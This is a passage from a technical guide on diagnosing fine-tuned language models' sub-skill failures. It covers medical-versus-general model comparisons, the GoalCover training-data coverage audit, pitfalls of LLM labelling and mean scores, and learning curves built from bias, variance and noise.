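If the same applies in medicine, new facts about heart drugs would be most likely to disturb what the model already knew about other heart drugs, so the damage would fall in the specialty the developer was trying to improve. In the experiments, training the model to stay close to its own earlier outputs reduced this disturbance. Freezing some of the weights also helped when the task required no new facts.

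*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises earlier findings that a model faced with an unfamiliar question tends to imitate the answers to unfamiliar training examples, and that newly learned answers become more likely even in unrelated contexts. For example, if a drug from the new training examples keeps turning up in answers to questions about other conditions, those examples are a likely source of the error.

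Most of these experiments used short factual questions, but *Stick to What You Know* (2026) reproduced Gekhman and colleagues' effect with more general instruction data. It also compared several ways of matching training examples to a model's existing knowledge. A developer can roughly check this match by testing the base model on the question from each training example before fine-tuning. Examples it consistently gets wrong probably contain new facts. The developer can then run the slice on copies of the model saved during training to see when the sub-skill got worse. Because models learn new facts slowly, a decline late in training would fit this explanation but would not prove it.

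### Does specialised training help more than general ability?

Some researchers think a better general model will usually fix a weakness in a specialty. In *Generalist Versus Specialist*, Spichak (2026) quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT as saying that large general models often outperform smaller bespoke ones once the general models can incorporate data from specialty domains. Part of a general model's advantage may therefore come from better coverage of the specialty in its original training.

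Much of the evidence comes from comparing medical models with their own base models. Jeong and colleagues compared seven medical language models with their bases on 13 sets of medical questions. Most of the medical models had gone through continued pretraining, which is further training on a field's ordinary texts, such as journal articles. With three worked examples in the prompt, the medical model was significantly better than its base in 12.1% of comparisons and significantly worse in 38.2%. The other 49.8% were statistical ties. The researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons, and doing so would have produced more ties.

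*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025) extended the earlier study with questions about real clinical notes, which differ a lot from journal articles in language and layout. On these questions, the medical models won 26.7% of comparisons with their base models and lost 56.7%. The researchers then fine-tuned both the medical and the base model in each pair on the test tasks' own training data. After this, starting from a medical model gave a small average advantage of 1.6 percentage points on questions of medical knowledge, but no significant overall advantage on clinical notes. This suggests that earlier training on medical text may add little once a developer has good examples of the actual job.

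These results are mainly of historical interest, since the models were built on Llama 2, Llama 3 and an early Mistral. Dorfner and colleagues tested models of the same generation and also found that the medical ones generally did worse, especially on tasks that were not mainly about medical knowledge. OpenBioLLM-70B was much worse than its base model at assigning diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries. Among the exceptions, Med42-70B answered 56.5% of the *New England Journal of Medicine* cases correctly, compared with 43.5% for the general Llama 2 model of the same size.

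Dorfner and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on examples may do less damage than continued pretraining, but note that their data can't settle this. Their figures are mixed. OpenBioLLM-8B, which they class as fine-tuned only, trailed its general counterpart by 34 points on the journal's cases, while BioMistral-7B, which had continued pretraining, trailed its own by only 9. It is also unclear which version of Llama OpenBioLLM-8B started from, which makes the comparison harder.

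In April 2026, Ren and colleagues reported more favourable results for medical training, at least on exams. They tested 13 medical models with fewer than 10 billion parameters on eight sets of mostly exam-style questions, and 12 beat their base models. The exception, ClinicalGPT-R1, seems to have had faulty weights.

Some of these gains disappeared on MR-Bench, which uses 1,000 hospital admissions to test whether a model can fill in a medication missing from a patient's list or choose the right procedures. The wrong options include drugs that would interact dangerously with the right one.

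| Medical model | Base model | Change on exam-style questions | Change on MR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | Gemma 3 4B | +17% | −27% |
| m1-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | +10% | −3% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | +7% | +1% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | +12% | +31% |
| MedS³-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | +14% | +52% |

The changes are relative to the base model's score, so a weak base makes them look larger. All nine medical models built on Llama improved on MR-Bench, by 23% to 52%. The HuatuoGPT-o1 rows compare two base models that the developers trained with the same method. The weaker base improved a great deal and the stronger one hardly at all. A lack of improvement after fine-tuning therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the examples were bad, because the base model may have already learned the same material.

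The results for MedGemma-4B show why the comparison has to use the cases the fine-tuned model fails on. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, which describes the MedGemma models, reports only minor losses on general tests. Neither those tests nor the exam questions would have revealed a 27% drop on hospital decisions.

Progress in general models also mattered. Qwen3-8B, a newer general model with no medical fine-tuning, scored 0.436 on MR-Bench, the highest of the small models. It also had the highest average on the exam-style questions. GPT-5 scored 0.641 on MR-Bench, the highest of the larger general models in the study. Size alone can't explain these results, since Qwen3-8B is no larger than most of the medical models it beat. But newer models differ from older ones in both training data and reasoning ability, and the ranking can't show which one made the difference.

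Adaptation seems to help most when the base model was originally trained on little relevant data. In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (April 2026), Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues trained three existing models further on about 7.3 million German medical documents. They then merged each one with its original version to restore its ability to follow instructions.

| Model | German medical tests before | After training and merging |
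|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 49.7% | 56.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.1% | 65.3% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 71.9% | 74.9% |

An LLM judge also compared the models' written answers. The original Qwen2.5-7B beat the original 24-billion-parameter model in 9% of comparisons, and the adapted Qwen2.5-7B beat it in 31%. Specialised training therefore partly compensated for the smaller size, though the larger general model still won most of the time. The judge preferred the original 24-billion-parameter model to its adapted version, even though the adapted version had a slightly higher test score. The researchers suspect that their merging method works less well for large models.

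The two smaller models also hallucinated less and left out less after adaptation, the opposite of what Dorfner and colleagues found. However, both models became wordier, and Mistral-7B mixed languages in 207 of 216 answers, up from 12 before adaptation. An LLM judge identified these faults, so the exact counts are uncertain, but a change that large is unlikely to be the judge's error. Training can improve a model's medical knowledge and still make its answers unusable for another reason, so it helps to read the fine-tuned model's answers next to the base model's as well as compare scores.

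### Comparisons between finished products

Comparisons between commercial products attract more attention but are less informative about fine-tuning. In *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (2025), Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues tested two AI products for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, against three general models. *Nature Medicine* published an expanded version with newer models in June 2026.

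The study used three tests. The first had 500 questions from MedQA, a set written in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The second had 500 prompts from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, and a panel of LLMs graded the answers. The third had 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone, a New York health system, had asked its internal version of GPT. Twelve physicians rated the answers to these from 1 to 4 without knowing which system had written them. The percentages below come from EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*, and the physicians' ratings come from the study's *Peer Review File* (2026).

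| System | MedQA | HealthBench | Physicians' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3% | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | above 89.6% | 88.0% | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | above 89.6% | 77.0% | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6% | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3% | 3.17 |

The physicians' ratings are the best evidence here. MedQA and HealthBench are public, so the general models may have seen the questions in training. The study also used the three general models it was testing as the judges on HealthBench. The hospital's questions had never been public, and all twelve physicians ranked the general models above the clinical products.

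A peer reviewer objected that the researchers had queried the clinical products by hand through a web browser but the general models through an API, a direct connection for software. Hidden instructions, length limits and search settings can differ between the two. Vishwanath and colleagues replied that the clinical products offered no public API, and listed the difference as a limitation. OpenEvidence has called for a retraction, alleging serious flaws in the methods and an undisclosed conflict of interest. According to Spichak, the researchers stand by the study and say they disclosed their interests as the rules required.

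Even with identical querying conditions, the study couldn't have isolated the effect of fine-tuning. The clinical products rely on retrieval from medical sources, and the general models had web search switched on. The companies haven't disclosed how their products work, so nobody outside them can run the matching base model. Vishwanath and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say for certain why the products did worse. OpenEvidence's lowest rating was for clarity, and UpToDate declined to answer 19% of the physicians' questions, but neither weakness clearly indicates a lack of medical training data.

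Feng and colleagues found the opposite the same month. Their 620 questions came from physicians who used OpenEvidence, and 149 physicians compared pairs of answers in their own specialties. On accuracy, OpenEvidence's wins exceeded its losses by 24.7 percentage points, while none of the three general models had more wins than losses. OpenEvidence ran the survey, and only 1.2% of the physicians it contacted completed it. The researchers who analysed the results had no affiliation with the company.

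The source of the questions may explain part of the disagreement. One study used questions that clinicians had chosen to ask a general model, and the other used questions they had chosen to ask OpenEvidence. But this can't explain all of it, because Feng and colleagues' physicians also preferred OpenEvidence on a sample of HealthBench questions, where Vishwanath and colleagues' LLM judges had put it far behind. The studies also differed in their graders, comparison methods and model versions.

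*Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found that most of the medical models it tested did no better than several general ones. But the models also differed in age, size and overall ability, so the researchers warn against concluding that medical fine-tuning doesn't work.

Legal AI has had a similar debate. Harvey (2025) reported in May that seven models did better on BigLaw Bench than the Harvey system it had first tested less than a year earlier. The company said this was because general models had improved at basic legal reasoning. But BigLaw Bench is Harvey's own test, and Harvey optimised the models for its own software and ran them inside it. The result shows that newer general models had made the older system obsolete as a starting point, but it does not show that they could do the same work without legal customisation. Harvey has since resumed training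 models for legal tasks.

The report also shows why one strong model isn't enough for the comparison. Gemini 2.5 Pro was excellent at legal drafting but weak at trial preparation and oral argument, where it handled complex rules of evidence such as hearsay poorly. A developer who used it as the only stronger model for a slice about evidence might have concluded that the task was too hard for any model, even though models from other companies handled those rules better.

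## Checking which sub-skills the training data cover

When only the stronger model succeeds at a sub-skill, the next step is to examine the fine-tuning dataset. In this audit, the developer estimates how many examples demonstrate the sub-skill, how good they are and how much they vary. The audit doesn't require training a model, so the developer can also do it before fine-tuning starts.

An audit can show that examples of a sub-skill are scarce or poor. It can't show that this is why the model fails.

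### Keyword counts, expert labels and clusters

The simplest audit is a keyword count. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues used keyword lists when they tested GoalCover, and their cardiology list has eight terms, including "cardiac", "heart", "ECG" and "coronary". Anyone can see which keyword caused an example to be counted. But this list would miss a question about atrial fibrillation that used none of the eight terms, and their drug list could count laboratory results by mistake because it includes "mg" and "ml". Keyword searches can also miss misspelled words. In *Comparing how Large Language Models perform against keyword-based searches* (2026), a keyword tool returned nothing for any of 21 misspellings of "retail".

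Specialties also share vocabulary. Yan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *What Does Neuro Mean to Cardio?*, sorted more than 24,000 medical exam questions into 15 specialties. For the six most common, they compared the clinical terms in the training questions with those in the test questions. The overlap averaged 63.4% within a specialty and 32.8% between different specialties, even after they removed terms shared by four or more of the six. A list of cardiology terms will therefore match some questions from other specialties.

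A program can identify relevant examples more reliably when it can check the sub-skill directly. *AutoSFT* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that revises fine-tuning data automatically. It uses a program to check whether an example demonstrates a capability such as repeating an instruction word for word without using commas. A similar program could extract every sum of money from a bill and check whether the summary includes it. This would separate examples that report the sums from examples that teach the model to omit them.

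Experts can recognise a cardiology question whatever words it uses, but they are expensive and don't always agree. When a medical expert and three medical graduates checked the specialties of 200 of Yan and colleagues' questions, their agreement was 0.84, where 1 is perfect (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 0.94). A single reader also misses relevant passages, even on easy topics. In *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025), a human annotator found 91% of the paragraphs that a panel of three experts had classed as about wages or labour. Experts can rarely read a whole dataset, and a small random sample is little use for checking rare sub-skills. If 1% of the examples demonstrate a sub-skill, a sample of 200 will contain about two of them.

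Clustering requires no list of sub-skills. A program turns each example into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its text, and groups examples with similar numbers. However, these groups tend to reflect subject matter rather than sub-skill. *Capturing LLM Capabilities via Evidence-Calibrated Query Clustering* (2026) found that embeddings mainly separate questions by surface topic, even when questions on different topics need the same capability. *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic* (2026) clustered a model's written solutions to maths problems, and 81.8% of the clusters consisted mostly of one topic. The figure was 36.9% when it clustered the model's internal activations instead.

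Topic clusters might be good enough for finding cardiology questions, but they would work badly for sums of money, since bills about highways, defence and schools all appropriate funds and would fall into different clusters. There is also evidence that such clusters help little in choosing training data. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) clustered 50,000 reasoning examples by text embedding, and no cluster beat a random selection of similar size by even one percentage point.

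Clustering also misses the worst gaps, because a sub-skill with no examples forms no cluster. *Less is Enough* (2026) tries to solve this by breaking a model's activations down into features that correspond to recognisable concepts. It then looks for features that matter to the task but that the dataset does not activate.

### Labels from a language model

An LLM can apply a written definition to every example, which makes it cheaper than an expert and more flexible than a keyword list. How strictly it applies the definition can change the result a great deal. Yan and colleagues had GPT-3.5, now an old model, name each question's specialty. With a single prompt, it was right 73% to 80% of the time. They then used five prompts and kept only the questions for which at least three gave the same answer. This raised accuracy to 90.8% and kept 89.1% of the questions. Requiring the same answer from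 all five raised accuracy to 97.8% but kept only 49.2% of the questions.

The stricter rule didn't affect all specialties equally. It cut cardiology questions from 3,000 to 2,122 (29%) and respiratory questions from 1,253 to 395 (68%). A developer who used only the strict rule might have concluded that the dataset had a serious gap in respiratory medicine, when much of the difference came from disagreement among the prompts. A newer model would probably label more accurately, but some questions belong to several specialties. When Yan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 assign more than one specialty where appropriate, it found only 52% of the specialties that the medical expert had assigned.

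LLMs can also mistake the presence of a word for relevance. Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, inserted search queries into passages of random words and had nine LLMs rate the passages' relevance. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4 rated about 26% of these passages "perfectly relevant". GPT-4o was not easily fooled. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026) reports a more natural case, in which an LLM selecting papers for a review of open-source software included a study of diabetes management because it mentioned open-source software for delivering insulin. The paper also describes the opposite mistake, in which an LLM excluded a study because the topic of interest was only part of what it covered, though human reviewers kept it. An LLM auditing bills could similarly underrate a highway bill's relevance to appropriations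 if appropriating money is only part of what the bill does.

When a sub-skill is rare, even a low false-positive rate can greatly inflate the count. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 examples demonstrate cardiology, and that an LLM recognises 90% of these but wrongly accepts 5% of the rest. It will count 670 examples, of which 180 are real and 490 are false. A specialist who checks 100 of the accepted examples would find that about 27 are real, and the developer can then reduce the count accordingly. Finding the 20 that the LLM missed is harder, because they are scattered among 9,330 rejected examples. A keyword search of the rejected examples is a quick way to look for them.

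### How GoalCover works

GoalCover adds a procedure for deciding which sub-skills to audit. The developer first states a goal, such as building a medical question-answering system for clinical decision support. An LLM responds with clarifying questions, such as which specialties the system should cover and how strongly it should warn about drug interactions. Each round of questions builds on the earlier answers:

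Q_t(G) = f_question(G, R_{t−1})

Here G is the goal, R_{t−1} is the developer's previous answers, and f_question is a call to the LLM. The rounds continue until the specification covers everything the system is meant to do. The LLM then breaks the goal into a set of subgoals, S = {s₁, …, s_k}, which should meet three conditions:

- Together, the subgoals make up the whole goal: G = s₁ ∪ s₂ ∪ … ∪ s_k.
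- No two subgoals overlap: sᵢ ∩ sⱼ = ∅ for i ≠ j.
- Each subgoal is a single capability that a developer can evaluate separately: |sᵢ| = 1.

Real sub-skills often don't meet the second condition. For example, a question about the dose of a heart drug requires knowledge of both cardiology and pharmacology.

Next, an LLM judge compares every training example with every subgoal s. For an example with input xᵢ and output yᵢ, it gives a support score A(xᵢ, yᵢ, s) on a six-point rubric and writes a short explanation, rᵢ.

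| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | Directly demonstrates the capability |
| 0.8 | Clearly relevant, with minor gaps |
| 0.6 | Relevant and supports the goal |
| 0.4 | Somewhat relevant but not ideal |
| 0.2 | Barely connected |
| 0.0 | Irrelevant or counterproductive |

The lowest score, 0.0, could go to a summary that omits every sum of money in a bill or to a summary of a bill that mentions no money, although only the first trains the model to omit sums.

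GoalCover then averages the scores over all N examples:

Ā(s) = (1/N) Σᵢ A(xᵢ, yᵢ, s)

It reports a gap if Ā(s) is below the threshold τ. For each such subgoal, it collects the explanations for all examples that individually scored below the same threshold:

R_low(s) = {rᵢ : A(xᵢ, yᵢ, s) < τ}

An LLM summarises these explanations to describe what is missing, and another LLM call turns the summary into recommendations. The recommendations may be new synthetic examples or advice, such as collecting cardiology cases.

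For a narrow sub-skill, most examples score low because they are about something else, so the summary may add little new information. After the researchers removed cardiology questions from a medical dataset, GoalCover reported that the remaining content covered other topics and used little specialty terminology. A separate summary of the examples that scored between 0.2 and 0.6 would probably be more useful, because these touch on the sub-skill but demonstrate it badly.

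### The removal test

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues tested whether support scores change when data are missing. They took 5,000 bills with summaries, 5,000 programming instructions and 1,000 medical questions, and chose three subgoals for each set. They then removed every example that matched a keyword list for one subgoal and compared the mean scores before and after. The samples were not random, because the researchers included extra examples that matched the lists to ensure there would be some to remove for each subgoal.

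The table gives all the legal and medical results, with the targeted sub-skill in bold.

| Removed | Sub-skill scored | Before | After | Relative change | Examples kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills about money | Legislative summaries | 0.769 | 0.767 | −0.26% | 25.4% |
| | **Monetary preservation** | 0.577 | 0.400 | −30.75% | |
| | Healthcare terminology | 0.232 | 0.281 | +21.11% | |
| Bills about healthcare | Legislative summaries | 0.769 | 0.768 | −0.13% | 47.0% |
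| | Monetary preservation | 0.577 | 0.577 | −0.15% | |
| | **Healthcare terminology** | 0.232 | 0.022 | −90.58% | |
| Cardiology questions | Clinical reasoning | 0.222 | 0.220 | −0.87% | 93.6% |
| | **Cardiology expertise** | 0.068 | 0.050 | −26.28% | |
| | Drug information | 0.048 | 0.045 | −6.13% | |
| Drug questions | Clinical reasoning | 0.222 | 0.221 | −0.54% | 90.3% |
| | Cardiology expertise | 0.068 | 0.070 | +2.00% | |
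| | **Drug information** | 0.048 | 0.039 | −19.38% | |

In the programming data, removing machine-learning instructions lowered the score for machine-learning libraries from 0.090 to 0.076, and removing web instructions lowered the score for web frameworks from 0.141 to 0.128.

The paper reports that targeted sub-skills fell by 25.6% on average and the others by 2.1%, but neither figure matches the published rows. The unweighted mean of the six targeted rows is a fall of 31.9%, or 20.2% without healthcare terminology. The twelve other rows rose by 1.6% on average, mostly because healthcare terminology rose when the money bills were removed. The paper also reports p < 0.001 for the difference, from a paired test across the removal experiments. A paired t-test on the six published results, comparing each target with the average of the other two sub-skills, gives a p-value of about 0.04. The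 general pattern still holds, since the targeted sub-skill changed the most in all six removals.

### What the test proves

The test shows that the judge gives higher scores to examples that match the keyword list than to examples that don't. This follows from how averages work. If a fraction ρ of the examples remains and their scores stay the same, then

Ā_before = ρ × Ā_kept + (1 − ρ) × Ā_removed.

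The mean can fall only if the removed examples scored higher on average than the rest. Solving for Ā_removed gives the average score of the examples that matched each list.

| Sub-skill | Average score of examples that matched the list | Average score of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Monetary preservation | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Healthcare terminology | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Cardiology expertise | 0.33 | 0.05 |

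A judge would produce this pattern whether it assessed the cardiology correctly or only detected the word "cardiac". A better test would remove examples that specialists had selected, or add ones that contain the right words but don't demonstrate the sub-skill. GPT-4o, one of the two judges Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues used, did well on Alaofi and colleagues' version of this test, which is some reassurance that it doesn't rely only on keywords.

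The results also suggest that a single threshold would not work. Bills that matched none of the money terms still averaged 0.40 for monetary preservation, while the corresponding figure for healthcare was 0.02. The list may have missed some bills that provide money, such as those that authorise "such sums as may be necessary" without giving a figure, or the judge's scores may have been too high. With τ at 0.3, GoalCover would not have reported a gap in monetary preservation even after three quarters of the bills were removed. With τ at 0.5, it would have reported that gap, but also gaps in all three medical sub-skills before any removal.

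No model was trained on the reduced datasets, so the test doesn't show that the gaps would cause failures. The paper's one training experiment used financial reports and tested none of these removals. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered medical text out of a general training corpus and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters from scratch. The largest models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. This is good evidence that missing data can cause a failure in one subject. But these models had seen almost no medical text, whereas a model fine-tuned without cardiology examples has usually already seen a lot of cardiology text.

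Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues acknowledge that removing examples by keyword creates tidier gaps than those in real datasets. A real dataset may have plenty of cardiology questions but outdated answers, or cover common heart conditions and leave out rare ones. They also warn against relying on any single medical result. The fall in cardiology was only 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they didn't repeat the experiment with other random samples. They attribute the low medical scores partly to the dataset, PubMedQA, whose yes, no or maybe answers give models little room to show specialist knowledge.

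### Dependence on the judge and the decomposition

GoalCover relies on one judge at a time, and its developers suggest comparing several. Comparing them would show where they disagree but would miss any bias they share. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two independent clinicians and four LLM judges rated the same 50 answers, and all four LLM judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician.

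Overall agreement with experts can also be misleading. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found agreement rates of 0.66 to 0.96 in 13 studies, with a median of 0.83. But if only 5% of examples involve cardiology, a judge that scores every example zero for cardiology will agree with an expert on about 95% of them. The developer should therefore check the judge separately for each sub-skill, using a set that contains many examples of it. *AI Consilium* (2026) makes a similar recommendation for grading medical answers, because a judge that agrees with physicians about factual completeness may not agree with them about safety.

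The choice of subgoals matters at least as much, because an audit can't find a gap in a sub-skill that nobody listed. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues argue that the removal test indirectly supports their decomposition, since overlapping subgoals would not have separated so cleanly. But they wrote the test's subgoals themselves to simulate the result of the clarifying questions, and matched each targeted subgoal with a keyword list. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether the questions would lead a developer to the right subgoals.

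LLMs don't always divide a task into the same sub-skills. *SkillEval* (2026) had an LLM name the skills that test questions require. Two independent runs produced names with a word overlap of 0.73, where 1 means identical wording. When the LLM also saw the solutions, the overlap with the original names fell to 0.37. Different names can describe the same skill, so these figures probably exaggerate the disagreement. Still, a developer could have an LLM list the sub-skills several times and ask a specialist to look for any that appear in only some of the lists.

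### Why the mean score can mislead

GoalCover's mean score for a sub-skill measures the share of examples in a dataset that support it, not the number. If 500 of a dataset's 10,000 examples fully demonstrate cardiology and the rest have nothing to do with it, the mean score for cardiology is 500/10,000 = 0.05. A dataset with 100 such examples out of 200 has a mean of 0.5. With a threshold of 0.3, GoalCover would report a gap only in the first dataset, even though that dataset has five times as many cardiology examples.

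The mean was also misleading in the removal test. When the researchers removed the money bills, the mean score for healthcare terminology rose from 0.232 to 0.281. But only 1,270 of the 5,000 bills remained, so the sum of the healthcare scores fell from about 1,160 to 357, and the dataset lost more than two thirds of its support for healthcare terminology.

A mean also doesn't show how the support is distributed. The medical questions that matched no cardiology term averaged 0.05, which could mean that one in twenty demonstrated cardiology perfectly or that one in four was barely connected to it. There were so many of these questions that they contributed about 69% of the total cardiology score.

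Evidence from training suggests that the number of examples of a skill usually matters more than their share of the data. Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning Data*, trained early LLaMA models on a fixed set of maths and programming examples and added varying amounts of general conversation. Maths scores barely changed as the share of maths examples fell. Programming scores fluctuated, possibly because the conversations contained some code in a different style.

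A sub-skill's share of the training data can matter when a developer trains for a fixed number of steps, because the model gets less practice on a sub-skill with a smaller share. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports abrupt changes in what models learn as the mixing ratio changes. But raising the share by repeating or reweighting existing examples gives the model nothing new to learn from. In an experiment by He and colleagues, a single AI agent revised a dataset over 33 rounds. It changed only the proportions of the categories, and its scores did not improve after the ninth round.

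Even the count of a sub-skill's own examples is incomplete, because a model can learn from related ones. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) estimates the effective amount of data for a domain i as

|Dᵢ| + kᵢ × |D₋ᵢ|^αᵢ

where |Dᵢ| is the amount of data from the domain itself, |D₋ᵢ| is the amount from all other domains, and kᵢ and αᵢ describe how much of the latter carries over. This transfer can be large. In Yan and colleagues' experiments, training on neurology questions alone raised a Llama model's accuracy in cardiology from 64.0% to 69.9%, about as much as training on cardiology questions did (69.3%).

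### What to report beside the mean

A useful audit reports the number, quality and variety of good examples for each sub-skill. Quality scores alone can be as misleading as shares. *FineMedLM-o1* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports counts and quality scores for its medical dataset of about 305,000 examples. Thyroid surgery had the highest average quality of the 29 specialties, 8.70 out of 10, but only 91 examples. Cardiology averaged 8.40 and had 10,152 examples. An LLM assigned the scores by rating only the questions, so the scores don't show whether the answers were correct.

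Only about 105,000 of the examples fall under one of the 29 specialties. The rest are in broader categories such as "Other Departments", and some of those may well involve the heart. An audit should therefore report how many examples it couldn't classify, and someone should read a sample of them.

What makes an example good for training is uncertain. In *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026) sorted examples by several simple measures and trained models on the low, middle and high groups. Response ratio, which reflects how much of an example is the answer, predicted the benefit of training better than the common alternatives. This is a reason to be wary of one-word answers like PubMedQA's, but measuring response ratio doesn't replace having a specialist check whether the answers are right.

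The examples for each sub-skill should be varied, because 500 questions about high blood pressure won't teach a model much about heart rhythm. Clustering is more useful for checking variety than for finding the sub-skill, since a developer who has already collected the cardiology examples can use it to find near-duplicates and see which conditions dominate.

| Measure | Cardiology questions | Sums of money in bills |
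|---|---|---|
| Count | Examples that score 0.8 or higher, corrected after a specialist checks a sample | Bills with sums whose summaries report them |
| Quality | Share of sampled answers that a cardiologist accepts | Share of sampled summaries with every amount and recipient right |
| Variety | Number of conditions and types of question | Number of types of bill and ways of stating an amount |
| Harmful examples | Answers that are wrong or out of date | Summaries that omit or misstate a sum |

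## Testing whether more data on the sub-skill would reduce the errors

An audit might find only 100 good cardiology questions in a dataset, but it can't show whether a model trained on 1,600 would make fewer errors. To find out, the developer has to train the model on different numbers of cardiology questions and compare errors on the test slice. If adding cardiology questions reduces the errors and adding the same number of other questions doesn't, that is good evidence of a coverage gap.

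### Three sources of error

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, examined why predictive models make more mistakes about some groups of people than about others. They split a group's average error into three parts:

error = noise + bias + variance

Suppose a developer trains the same model many times, each time on a different random sample of examples. The resulting models will disagree about some questions, partly because they learned from different examples. Variance is the error that comes from this disagreement. Bias is the difference between the answer most of the models give and the best possible answer from the same input. Noise is the error that remains even in the best possible answer, because the input doesn't contain enough information to settle the question.

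| Part | Example from the medical assistant | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | The model saw five questions about a heart condition and learned a rule that holds for only some patients | More examples |
| Bias | The model can't combine several findings, however many examples it sees | A more capable model |
| Noise | The right treatment depends on a test result that the question leaves out | Adding the missing information to the input |

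When answers are scored only as right or wrong, the terms in the sum need weights. If the typical answer is wrong, a model that gives a different answer may be right, so disagreement reduces the error instead of adding to it.

The split also assumes that the training examples are correct and resemble the test cases, so it is a good guide when there are too few examples but a poor one when the examples are bad. If every summary in a legal dataset leaves out the sums of money, a model trained on any random sample of them will learn to do the same. The error then counts as bias, even though the data caused it and a more capable model would learn the same habit. Adding more of these summaries wouldn't help, but using summaries that include the sums might.

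In one case, Chen and colleagues used clinical notes from 25,879 intensive care patients to predict which would die in hospital. As the training set grew, errors fell for all five ethnic groups and appeared to level off. A group's share of the data did not determine its error. Hispanic patients had the lowest error although they made up 3.4% of the data, compared with 70.8% for White patients.

In another case, a model predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, and it missed high-earning women more often than high-earning men. This gap shrank by 40% when the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. The researchers estimated that a gap of about four percentage points would remain with unlimited data of the same kind. The gap was widest among executives and managers, where the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men. They suggested that more detailed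 job categories, a way of reducing noise, might help. These models were much simpler than today's language models, but the three parts mean the same thing for both.

Bias and noise are hard to measure separately. But noise depends only on the input, so it is the same for every model given that input. If a stronger model makes fewer errors on the same questions, noise can't explain the difference.

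### A learning curve for one sub-skill

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a formula for how a group's error depends on the training data. If the group consists of the examples of one sub-skill, the formula is

error ≈ σ² n_g^(−p) + τ² n^(−q) + δ

Here n_g is the number of training examples of the sub-skill, and n is the number of all training examples, including those.

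The first term is the error that only examples of the sub-skill can reduce. A large σ² means the model has a lot to learn from them, and p determines how quickly it learns. The second term is the error that examples of any kind can reduce, for instance by teaching the model to read a clinical question carefully. The last term, δ, is the error from noise and bias that would remain even with unlimited data.

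Rolf and colleagues use simple cases to explain the equation's form. If a developer trained a separate model for each sub-skill, examples of other sub-skills would have no effect, so τ would be zero. If the sub-skill required nothing special, σ would be zero, and any example would be as useful as any other. They also work out a case in between, in which two groups follow the same pattern but start from different baselines. Data from both groups help the model learn the pattern, but only a group's own data help it learn that group's baseline.

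Two invented sub-skills show how much these differences can matter. Each has 100 examples in a dataset of 10,000, and p and q are both 0.5. Sub-skill A has σ² = 2, τ² = 5 and δ = 0.05. Sub-skill B has σ² = 0.2, τ² = 5 and δ = 0.23. Their errors are the same:

A: 2/√100 + 5/√10,000 + 0.05 = 0.20 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 30%

B: 0.2/√100 + 5/√10,000 + 0.23 = 0.02 + 0.05 + 0.23 = 30%

Neither the audit nor the test slice would distinguish them. Now suppose the developer adds 1,500 relevant examples for one of the sub-skills, so that n_g is 1,600 and n is 11,500:

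A: 2/√1,600 + 5/√11,500 + 0.05 ≈ 0.050 + 0.047 + 0.050 ≈ 14.7%

B: 0.2/√1,600 + 5/√11,500 + 0.23 ≈ 0.005 + 0.047 + 0.230 ≈ 28.2%

Sub-skill A had too few training examples, and adding more halves its errors. Sub-skill B had just as few, but most of its errors have another cause, so the same effort to add examples barely reduces them.

Even for A, each new example helps less than the one before. With p = 0.5, halving the first term takes four times as many examples. The first 300 extra examples would lower A's error by about 10 points, and the next 1,200 by only about 5.

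### Fitting the curve

A developer can begin to estimate the curve without collecting any new data. With 100 cardiology questions, they could train on random sets of 25, 50 and 100, test each model on the same slice and fit the formula to the errors. Each size needs several runs with different random sets, because a single set of 25 may be unusually good or bad. Chen and colleagues averaged 50 runs, which would be expensive with a large language model, and always kept at least 20% of the data for testing.

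The developer also has to vary the number of cardiology questions separately from the size of the whole dataset. Suppose every training set is a smaller copy of the full one, so that cardiology is always 1% of it. With p = q = 0.5, the formula then becomes

error ≈ (10σ² + τ²)/√n + δ

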